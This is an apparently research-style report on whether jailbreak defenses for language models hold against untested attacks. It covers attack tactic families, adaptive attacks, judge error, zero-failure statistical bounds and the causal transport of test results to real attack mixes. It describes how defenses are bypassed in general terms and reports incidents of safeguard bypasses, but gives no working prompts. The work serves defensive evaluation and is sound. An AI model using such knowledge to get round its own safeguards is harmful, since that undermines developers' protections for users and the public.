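# When can a jailbreak defense be expected to hold against attacks nobody has tested

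## What jailbreaks and defenses are, and how defenses are tested

A large language model is a computer program that produces text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Developers build it in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, from which it learns a good deal of dangerous knowledge. They then train it on example conversations and graded answers so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. The second stage gives the model a tendency to refuse, but the dangerous knowledge is still there, and the right wording can sometimes bring it out.

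A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model give help it is meant to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe it as a transformation. The attacker starts from a forbidden request, turns it into a different prompt, and succeeds if the reply fulfils the purpose of the original request. Some attackers wrap the request in a role or a rhetorical pretext. Others spread it over many turns of conversation, exploit languages that safety training covered poorly, or leave the writing to a second language model. A group of attacks that work in a similar way is a tactic family. (Prompt injection is a close relative: there the hostile text sits in a document or web page that an assistant reads on behalf of an innocent user. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker.)

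A defense is any measure meant to stop jailbreaks. Developers test defenses on attacks that already exist, then release the model to people who will invent new ones.

### The main kinds of defense

Safety training changes the model itself. Xu and colleagues found that it is among the most common approaches in the literature, partly because it adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. But each new model needs its own training, and it has to learn both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, two goals that can conflict.

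An option that takes fewer resources is to add instructions around the user's message, such as a reminder of the safety rules or a marker telling the model to treat the message as data. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) point out in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* that the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's message as one run of text, so what the attacker writes can counteract the added instructions.

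A filter is a classifier, usually a smaller AI system separate from the model, that reads the request before the model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it, and blocks what looks harmful. It can't stop attacks that it fails to recognize. Bayoumi and colleagues first built a defense that switched on only when a classifier flagged the request. They dropped the design because the classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73% of all the successful attacks. Filters can also wrongly block harmless requests. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.

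Monitors on internal activations examine the numbers a model computes while it processes text, rather than the text itself. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, a monitor of this kind was the strongest of five defenses and reduced the success rate of most attacks to nearly zero. Such monitors can also require little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter system that uses them and adds less than a fortieth as much computation as an earlier version did.

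Large developers combine these measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model (some of which read its activations), and later analysis of usage to find and disrupt abuse.

### An ordinary evaluation

The study by Bayoumi and colleagues is a good example to follow from start to finish because it is small and complete. It uses two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which anybody can download. They are far weaker than the systems companies sell today, so the numbers here mainly illustrate the method.

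The evaluation starts from a list of forbidden requests, in this case 300 from HarmBench, a public benchmark released in 2024. The researchers send each request to the model once without a defense and once with each defense. A judge, here a classifier that comes with HarmBench, checks each reply against the original request and marks it as a success if it is an instance of the forbidden behavior. The attack success rate is the share of attempts marked as successes. On Qwen, the rate fell from 34.0% without a defense to 9.7% with the strongest defense, which combines added instructions with a check on the output.

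They then ran a second test, in which another language model plays the attacker. It gets up to ten attempts at each request and rewrites its prompt after reading each reply. They also sent 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to measure how often each defense makes the model refuse them.

| Defense on Qwen2.5-7B | Success, one fixed prompt | Success, up to ten attempts | Harmless prompts refused |
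|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Message marked as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Both, plus output check | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

Every choice in this procedure can change the result, including which requests to test. AdvBench, an early benchmark, and JailbreakBench, a later set of 100 requests, are both still widely used, but Bayoumi and colleagues set them aside because even their undefended models refused almost everything on them (attacks succeeded 0.7% and 2.2% of the time). The problem is worse with the best commercial models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 15 defenses against 19 attacks but mostly left those models out because attacks on them hardly ever succeeded in pilot runs. Newer evaluations are designed to stay difficult. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) adds its own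 adversarial test to four public ones, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data.

Judges are a second source of trouble. Early ones searched replies for key words and made frequent mistakes. Most current judges are language models, which still count some failed attacks as successes and some successes as failures, and Luo and Han conclude that no approach clearly agrees best with human judgment. *JailMeter* (2026) presents a judge that counts a success only if the reply both takes up the malicious intent and answers the question completely; it matched human labels 97.27% of the time. Its error rate of nearly 3% matters more when attacks succeed 1% of the time than when they succeed 45% of the time, because at 1% the judge's mistakes could outnumber the real successes. Some evaluators therefore have several judges vote, as in AI4I's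 *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which put every apparent success before a panel of three.

The attack success rate also has several definitions. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and exactly one attempt at each request succeeds. The rate is 10% if it is averaged over attempts, but 100% if it is the share of requests that the attacker eventually got through. Luo and Han show that the literature uses both definitions, and a third that counts a request as broken if any of several variants of an attack succeeds. Readers can learn very little from a rate without knowing its unit, yet Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys judged attacks by success rate alone.

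### Static and adaptive attacks

The first test in the table used static attacks, meaning attacks designed before the defense existed or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is developed against a particular defense, using feedback from it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only adaptive attacks test a defense convincingly. They used them to break twelve published defenses, most with success rates above 90%.

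How much an attacker can adapt depends on access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- With access to the full model, the attacker can inspect its parameters and internal states, and can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output.
- With access to scores, the attacker sees only what comes out, but that includes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. These show whether an attempt came close.
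- With access to replies only, the attacker sees the finished text, as an ordinary user does.

The levels are not fully separate, because an attacker can develop a prompt on a downloaded model, with full access, and then try it on a commercial one. Luo and Han treat such transferred prompts as a separate category.

Most of the increase in the ten-attempt column came from trying again rather than from adapting to the model's replies. Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the test on 100 requests with an attacker that never saw the replies and learned only that each attempt had failed. It still got through on 41 of them against the strongest defense. Attacks described as "adaptive" also vary widely in effort. Bayoumi and colleagues used a small model with a small budget as their attacker, whereas Nasr and colleagues gave theirs large amounts of computation and ran a competition with more than 500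 human participants.

### From one set of attacks to another

The problem can now take an exact form. Write $M$ for the defended model, $h$ for a forbidden request, $x$ for the prompt the attacker sends, and $J$ for the judge, which returns 1 for a success. Call the mix of attacks in the evaluation the test distribution, $P$, and the mix that the defense will meet in use the target distribution, $Q$. The evaluation estimates

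$$R_P = \Pr_{(h,x)\sim P}\big[J(M(x),h)=1\big],$$

and the developer wants to know $R_Q$, the same quantity with $Q$ in place of $P$. Using the first as a forecast of the second is an inference, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the two are close. (The evaluation does not deliver $R_P$ exactly either: with 300 requests, the 9.7% above has a 95% confidence interval from 6.8% to 13.5%.)

The most obvious difference between test and use is the mix of attacks. Xu and colleagues put a filter in front of a version of Mistral, and it cut successes by 99% for an automated search attack but by only 21% for an attack that works through a long conversation. A test using only the first kind of attack would have made the filter look much more effective than it was.

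Real attackers may also have more skill or patience than the tester. Luo and Han included a baseline that sent the forbidden request repeatedly, with no disguise. Against Vicuna, an old open model, it succeeded on 58% of requests within five tries and 98% within 80. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it succeeded on only 5% within five tries and 9% within 80, so the effect of extra tries varies by model.

Developers replace models every few months, and a defense that works on one model may do nothing for another. In data from Xu and colleagues, a safety reminder removed 94% of one rhetorical attack's successes on a Llama model but about 1% on Mistral. Attacks can still work after the model changes. The research organization FAR.AI reports in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new model without modification.

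Finally, in actual use the attacker, rather than a test's judge, decides whether the answer helped. The attacker may be easier or harder to satisfy than a classifier. Even people who have seen the output can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker announced a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, the company replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

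### What it means for a defense to hold

Developers and critics use "hold" in at least three senses, and evidence for one of them can be close to worthless for another.

The loosest is a low average rate. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, and for requests about chemical weapons it reports 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A low average is useful for judging ordinary misuse by many people who try once or twice, but less useful for judging the risk from a determined attacker. If attempts were independent, which they surely aren't, an attacker with a 1.4% chance per attempt would have even odds of succeeding within about 50 tries.

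In a far stricter sense, a defense holds only if nobody breaks it at all. No large developer promises this, and Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible." Companies instead report the weaker result that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across most forbidden requests in a domain. In a typical test, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) spent over 1,700 hours without finding a method that reliably drew detailed answers to all the target questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That result does not rule out narrower successes.

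The last sense is that a successful attack is expensive. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ranks four models by the cost of jailbreaking them reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. In OpenAI's own tests, however, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests. The results probably differ because OpenAI measured the model's trained refusals, whereas FAR.AI attacked the model with its surrounding safeguards. A reader would judge the model's safety very differently depending on which result they saw. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set cost aside. They ask whether a defense can be broken, and they do not count a few days of computing time as real protection.

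These senses conflicted in June 2026, after the US government learned of a method for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12 it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* did not deny that a bypass might exist. It objected that the bypass was narrow, that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, and that the aim had always been to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce. The defense had failed if the standard is that nobody gets past it, but it was working as designed by Anthropic's own standard. By June 30, when the government lifted the controls, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it already knew the technique when it built the classifier.

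## How much a test result says about the attacks in the test

The same defense can look strong or weak depending on what its attack success rate counts. The rate can be the share of single attempts that succeed, the share of requests that succeed in at least one attempt, or the share of whole red-team campaigns that succeed.

### What counts as one attempt

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack's success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is defined only once the tester has stated which requests are in scope, what the attacker may do and what counts as success. Two success rates can be compared fairly only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own accurately. The paper gives an example from medicine, where nobody would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year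 survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate.

Published comparisons often fail on the first point. One earlier study of a Llama 2 model reported 89% for an attack that varies how the model samples its words, and 31% for an automated search attack. But the sampling attack got 392 replies to each request, whereas the search attack got one. If a request has a 1% chance of success per reply, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is

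$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98.$$

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the sampling attack and counted successes both per reply and per request. About 20% of single replies succeeded at nearly every setting, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as sampling became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for some requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others, which adds up over 49 tries. They also sent 160 undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with very random sampling, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the study they were checking had scored 88%, under a slightly different judge.

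The same effect appears at ordinary settings. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised requests to Llama 2. With one try each, none succeeded. With 100 tries each, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 as broken, a stricter judge counted half, and a rough manual check put the figure at 42%. Budgets can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat one that uses a fictional scenario by 64% to 32%, but the first had up to 25 tries and the second only one. When both had at most five, the fictional scenario won by 66% to 16%. (The change also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.)

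Companies' own figures can be just as hard to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts, with five replies sampled per prompt. That count supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw harmful output. The share of replies that are harmful matters too, because replies are what users receive, but it can't be calculated from the card. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

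Attacks also have settings of their own, such as which pretext to use, and papers tend to report the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one encoding attack in 36 configurations on 100 HarmBench requests:

| Target model | Average configuration | Best configuration | Broken by at least one of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
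| Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

The average applies to an attacker who picks a configuration blindly, the best figure to one who already knows which configuration works, and the last column to one who tries them all. Some of the increase in the last column may come from repetition alone, since trying 36 configurations also means making 36 attempts. Maple and colleagues accept that the best configuration measures a real threat, but they object that patching only that configuration leaves a model vulnerable to requests that succeed with other configurations. They tested two attacks on small open models, so the size of the gap on a commercial system is unknown.

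### Replies and verdicts that change

Because models pick words partly at random, the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests 20 times each on four small open models, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one verdict (refused, partly answered or answered). On Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the verdict based on all the runs 92.5% of the time. Most of the variation came from requests whose harm is debatable, especially those for copyrighted text.

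Replies to the same jailbreak prompt vary even more. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025), a judge scored ten replies to each prompt from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1. This variation is a modest problem for an average over hundreds of prompts, where it mostly cancels out, but a serious one for anyone who wants to know whether a particular prompt works or how bad the worst reply would be.

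The judge's verdicts can also be inconsistent. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge classified it as harmful ten times in a row. This cut success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they removed the judge's randomness, so the judge's inconsistency, rather than the attacks, had caused it.

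Asking the same judge again does little to correct its mistakes, because it tends to repeat them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten ratings of one item by one model provide as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. The paper covers judging in general rather than jailbreaks, but it suggests that ratings from a panel of different judges are more informative than ten ratings from one judge.

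Even a perfectly consistent judge can distort a comparison. Suppose a defense has a true success rate $\alpha$, and the judge recognizes a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures. The rate it reports will on average be

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. To correct for this, testers would need to measure the judge's errors separately for every system and every kind of attack, and few do.

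### What a clean result rules out

The most welcome result in a safety test is no successes at all. Suppose that each of $n$ prompts succeeds with the same unknown probability $p$, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of a clean run is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

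The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical statisticians call it the rule of three and have used it since at least 1983 to interpret trials in which no patient has a side effect.

Kaur applies the formula to AdvBench, which has 520 requests. If a defense blocks all of them, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The true rate could be anywhere below that. But a defense that fails once in a thousand attempts would still block all 520 requests 59% of the time, and it would fail about a thousand times over a million attempts in use.

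Another way to weigh the result is to compare two hypotheses, a higher failure rate $p_1$ and a lower one $p_0$. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n,$$

and multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by $\Lambda$ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the test taught the reader nothing. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts give 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to 44%. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same clean run gives 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%. So the test is good evidence about common failures and close to useless for rare ones.

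Kaur reverses this calculation to find how many prompts a test with no failures needs. In the last two rows, the alternative is a failure rate half as high.

| What the clean run should achieve | Failure rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such a defense passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of this rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds of this rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

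Testing for a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many prompts. If nobody can afford to run more than 100,000 prompts, even a perfect result would not halve the odds for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for such rare failures and look for other kinds of evidence. This conclusion applies only to categories of misuse with rates that low, and nobody knows which categories those are.

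The meaning of a single success in 520 depends on which success rates are being compared. If the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the result raises the odds of the higher rate by about half. If it is either 1% or 0.5%, the result favors the lower rate, because about five successes would be expected at 1%.

Comparing the failure rates of two defenses takes far more data than putting an upper bound on the failure rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new defense has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each defense. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

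### Prompts that share a template

All these figures are valid only if the prompts are independent, but testers often make many prompts from a few templates, such as by wrapping different requests in the same role-play story. If the story works on a model once, it will probably work again, so ten such prompts are less informative than ten unrelated ones.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. Suppose the prompts come in groups of $m$, each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, and any two outcomes in the same group have correlation $\rho$. The variance of a group's average is

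$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The term in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated prompts that would give an equally precise estimate.

Suppose a test uses 520 prompts built from 52 templates, ten from each, and none succeeds. If the prompts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.57%. With a mild correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the design effect is $1+9\times0.1=1.9$, so the effective sample size is 274 and the bound rises to about 1.1%. With a correlation of 0.74, the design effect is 7.66, the effective sample size is 68, and the bound is 4.3%. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is only a rough method. Using a beta-binomial model, which gives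 each template its own success rate, reduces the upper bounds to about 0.8% and 3.1%.

The higher correlation is a measured value, though it comes from mathematics questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared scores from 100 questions with 100 different templates and scores from ten templates with ten variants each. The standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. For programming tasks grouped by the project they came from, the typical correlation was only about 0.03. At the other extreme, the correlation is about 0.9 in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions with about 45 questions per underlying rule, so its thousands of questions give only as much information as roughly 130 independent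 ones.

None of these correlations comes from jailbreaks, so a tester would have to estimate one for their own prompts. With very few templates, the tester can't get that estimate from the test. For example, five hundred requests wrapped in one role-play story may cover the range of forbidden requests well, but they contain only one attack. If there is only one group, or every group happens to score the same, the usual calculation gives an interval of zero width. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, rightly does not treat such an interval as certainty.

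### Failed campaigns and positive controls

Outcomes depend on each other more strongly when the attacker adapts. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and bases each one on the last reply, the outcomes have different probabilities and shared causes. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, as does *Cortex*. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge from the first. By this rule, the 1,700 hours of red-teaming reported for *Constitutional Classifiers++* count as one trial for each person or team that worked separately.

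The number of campaigns is usually small, and the rule of three is too crude for small numbers. Under the exact formula, the next campaign's chance of success could still be as high as 26% after ten failed campaigns, and as high as 95% after one.

Yet one campaign can be worth thousands of fixed prompts if it separates weak defenses from strong ones. Write $q_1$ for the chance that the campaign breaks a defense that is too weak, and $q_0$ for the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the defense is weak by

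$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

In Kaur's illustration, a red team has a $q_1=0.9$ chance of breaking an unacceptable defense and a $q_0=0.1$ chance of breaking an acceptable one. If the team fails once, the odds that the defense is unacceptable fall ninefold. To shift the odds as much when the choice is between defense failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, none of which breaks the defense. If $q_0$ is 0.85 instead, one failure by the team lowers the odds by only a third. A red team that breaks almost every defense therefore provides little evidence about which ones are acceptable.

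The formula can't be used without a value for $q_1$. A red team may find nothing because the defense is good or because the team is poor at finding attacks. To tell which, the tester needs to measure how often the same team succeeds against a positive control, a system known to give the forbidden help. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report the team's success rate on them.

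The obvious control for a jailbreak defense is the same model with the defense switched off. Bayoumi and colleagues ran this control, and their fixed prompts succeeded 34% of the time on the undefended Qwen model. Undefended models already refused nearly everything on AdvBench, so if no attacks had succeeded there with the defense on, the result would mostly have reflected the model's own refusals.

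Breaking a bare model is too easy a control for a layered commercial system, because it doesn't show that a team can find a rare gap in several filters. A harder control would be a version of the system with a known gap, such as Fable 5 with the safeguards it had before Anthropic trained a classifier against the bypass reported in June 2026. If a red team that had never heard of the bypass failed to find it there, its failure to break the newer version would be weak evidence that the newer version is secure.

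### What the independence assumption leaves out

The zero-failure bound applies to the average failure rate over the prompts. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every request has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, or that one request in a thousand always gets through. A test with one try per request can't distinguish these cases. In the first case, an attacker with a thousand independent tries at a request would have a 63% chance of success. In the second, repeating a request wouldn't help, but anyone who found the weak request could use it every time.

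The bound also covers only the successes that the judge detects. If the judge detects 80% of real successes, 520 apparent failures give an upper bound of 0.72% instead of 0.57%.

Some causes affect every prompt at once. For example, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave more cautiously throughout. Adding prompts would then mostly measure the same caution again. This caution would also undermine a positive control, because the red team's record against the reference system would overstate the team's chances against the more cautious model.

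Once a defense is deployed, attackers copy one another, so it can go months without a failure and then fail thousands of times in a day because someone posted a working method. Formulas that assume attempts are independent don't describe this pattern, and none of the bounds above covers a new method without a further assumption that links it to the tested attacks.

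## The conditions for carrying a result over to a different mix of attacks

If 520 independent attacks all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below 0.57% for attacks drawn from the test distribution. Suppose one tactic always works against the defense but makes up only one in 10,000 attacks in that distribution. There is a 95% chance that none of the 520 attacks uses it. If attackers use the tactic half of the time after release, the success rate in use will be at least 50%, even though the 0.57% bound was correct for the test distribution.

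Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general version of this argument. Take two models that behave identically except on certain trigger inputs, where one is safe and the other isn't. Triggers make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the test and at least a share $\delta$ of the inputs in use, and $L$ is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs. After $m$ randomly drawn test prompts, every method of estimating the risk in use has, for at least one of the two models, an expected error of at least

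$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

With the numbers above and $L=1$, that comes to 12 percentage points. If the test contains no triggers, the last factor is 1 however large $m$ is, so adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't help. Srivastava compares this to a self-driving car tested mostly without snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

Red teams don't draw prompts at random, and they can follow up on near misses. Srivastava also proves that following up gives no advantage if the weak spots are scattered so that replies contain no clues to where they are. In that construction, the weak spots are on average as rare in use as in the test, so the guaranteed error is much smaller. Real models' replies often contain clues, such as a partial answer, and adaptive attacks exploit them. These theorems describe the worst case rather than a typical defense.

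To get from the test to the target, a developer needs a linking assumption, which is a stated claim about what the test and target distributions share. A simple one is that each attack $a$ has the same chance of success $r(a)$ in both, and that no attack is more than $k$ times as common in the target as in the test. Then

$$R_Q=\sum_a r(a)\,Q(a)\;\le\; k\sum_a r(a)\,P(a)=k\,R_P.$$

With $k=10$, the bound of 0.57% on the test becomes 5.7% on the target. In the blind-spot example, $k$ is 5,000, and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%. A finite $k$ exists only if the test had some chance of including each kind of attack in the target, a condition known as external overlap.

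Machine-learning researchers call this problem domain adaptation. A system's success on new data depends on how similar the new data are to the old, and *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions about the two make success possible. The theory described next deals with assumptions about cause and effect.

### Causal graphs and selection nodes

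Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature on generalizing from experiments mostly lists "threats", or things that could go wrong, and rarely states the conditions under which generalizing is legitimate. They suspect that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because explicit assumptions attract criticism.

Their theory starts from a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. For each variable, a function computes its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the graph. A missing arrow is an assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another.

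The do-operator, written $do(x)$, represents an intervention that replaces the function for the variable $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function alone. So $P(y\mid do(x))$ is the chance of outcome $y$ if somebody sets $X$ to $x$, while $P(y\mid x)$ is the chance of $y$ among cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$. The two can differ a lot. For example, if a company turns on a strict filter only for suspicious accounts, the filtered accounts may have more successful jailbreaks than the others even though the filter works.

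To compare two populations, Pearl and Bareinboim turn the graph they share into a selection diagram by adding selection nodes. A selection node $S$ points to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations, either in its function or in the distribution of its background factors. Omitting a node is a stronger assumption than including one, because it means that the variable works the same way in both populations. Someone who doesn't know what the populations share has to put a node on every variable, and then no result carries over.

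Suppose researchers can experiment in one population but only observe a second. An asterisk marks quantities in the second population. The effect $P^*(y\mid do(x))$ is transportable if the experiments and observations together determine a single value for it in every model that fits the diagram.

Theorem 1 of the paper gives a way to check whether an effect is transportable. Researchers write the move to the second population as one more condition, $s$, and rewrite $P(y\mid do(x),s)$ using the do-calculus, three rules for dropping or exchanging conditions when the graph implies that certain variables are independent. The effect is transportable if they reach an expression, called a transport formula, where $s$ appears only in terms without a $do$. Terms with a $do$ but no $s$ are experimental results that hold in both populations, so researchers can take them from the experiment. Terms with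 $s$ but no $do$ are observations from the second population. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure that finds a transport formula whenever one exists and otherwise shows that none does.

### Age, language skills and a biological marker

Three examples recur in this work, and *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) lists their formulas side by side. In each, researchers run a randomized trial of a treatment $x$ in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect on an outcome $y$ in New York, where a third variable, $z$, has a different distribution.

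In the first example $z$ is age, and New Yorkers are older. If the cities differ only in what determines people's ages, the selection node points to $z$ and none points to $y$. The effect within each age group is then the same in both cities, and the researchers need only reweight the groups:

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z).$$

Demographers have used this calculation, called standardization, for over a century. The diagram adds the reason why it is valid.

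In the second example $z$ is language skills, which have no effect on the treatment or the outcome but are correlated with age, and nobody has recorded age. Suppose the two cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers acquire their language skills younger. The difference in $z$ is then irrelevant, and the Los Angeles result applies unchanged:

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=P(y\mid do(x)).$$

Reweighting by language skills would introduce an error, because people in New York and Los Angeles with the same level of skill probably differ in age. But if New Yorkers really are older, the result does need adjusting. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether a result carries over is a causal question that statistics on the recorded variables alone can't settle.

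In the third example the treatment affects $z$. It could be a biological marker, such as cholesterol, through which a drug partly affects heart disease. If the populations differ only in how the marker responds to the drug, the correct weights are the marker's distribution under treatment in the second population, $P^*(z\mid do(x))$. When no hidden factor influences both who takes the drug and the marker, ordinary observations of people who take it are enough:

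$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z\mid x).$$

### From patients to attacks

None of these papers is about jailbreaks, so applying their theory to jailbreak defenses is this report's own extension. The closest application is in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which considers steering vectors, changes to a language model's internal activations that alter its behavior. It asks whether a vector that makes a model more honest on one set of prompts would do so on other prompts or in other models, and notes that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted the theory that could answer this question.

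Let $d$ be the defense, $t$ the tactic family of an attack, and $y$ its success. The tester decides which defense is switched on, so $P(y\mid do(d),t)$ is simply the success rate measured for family $t$. If the test and the target differ only in their mix of families, the case is like that of age:

$$P^*(y\mid do(d))=\sum_t P(y\mid do(d),t)\,P^*(t).$$

Here $P^*(t)$ is the share of family $t$ in the target distribution. Suppose a test covers three families, with these invented numbers:

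| Tactic family | Share of test | Share of target | Success rate | Adds to test rate | Adds to target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60% | 20% | 1% | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Encoding | 30% | 20% | 2% | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Gradual persuasion | 10% | 60% | 20% | 2.0 points | 12.0 points |
| All attacks | 100% | 100% | | **3.2%** | **12.6%** |

The success rate quadruples even though the defense is as good against each family as before. The change in mix can also reverse a comparison between defenses. A second defense with success rates of 4%, 4% and 6% would score 4.2% on the test and look worse than the first, but in the target it would let through only 5.2% of attacks.

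Reweighting also makes the forecast less precise. If the test had 500 attacks, only 50 of them used persuasion. Ten of those succeeded, so the 95% confidence interval for persuasion's success rate is 11% to 33%. If persuasion makes up 60% of the target mix, that uncertainty alone gives a forecast between 7% and 20%. By comparison, the interval for the test's overall success rate of 3.2% is 2.0% to 5.1%.

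#### When the family is only a label

Researchers made up the tactic families, which may correspond only loosely to what makes an attack work. Suppose gradual persuasion succeeds half of the time for patient attackers and never for hurried ones. If 40% of the persuasion attacks in the test were patient, the measured rate is 20%. If 80% are patient in the target mix, the family's rate there is 40%, and the overall rate is 24.6%, about twice the forecast. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal found this much variation in a real family when they changed the configuration of a single encoding attack.

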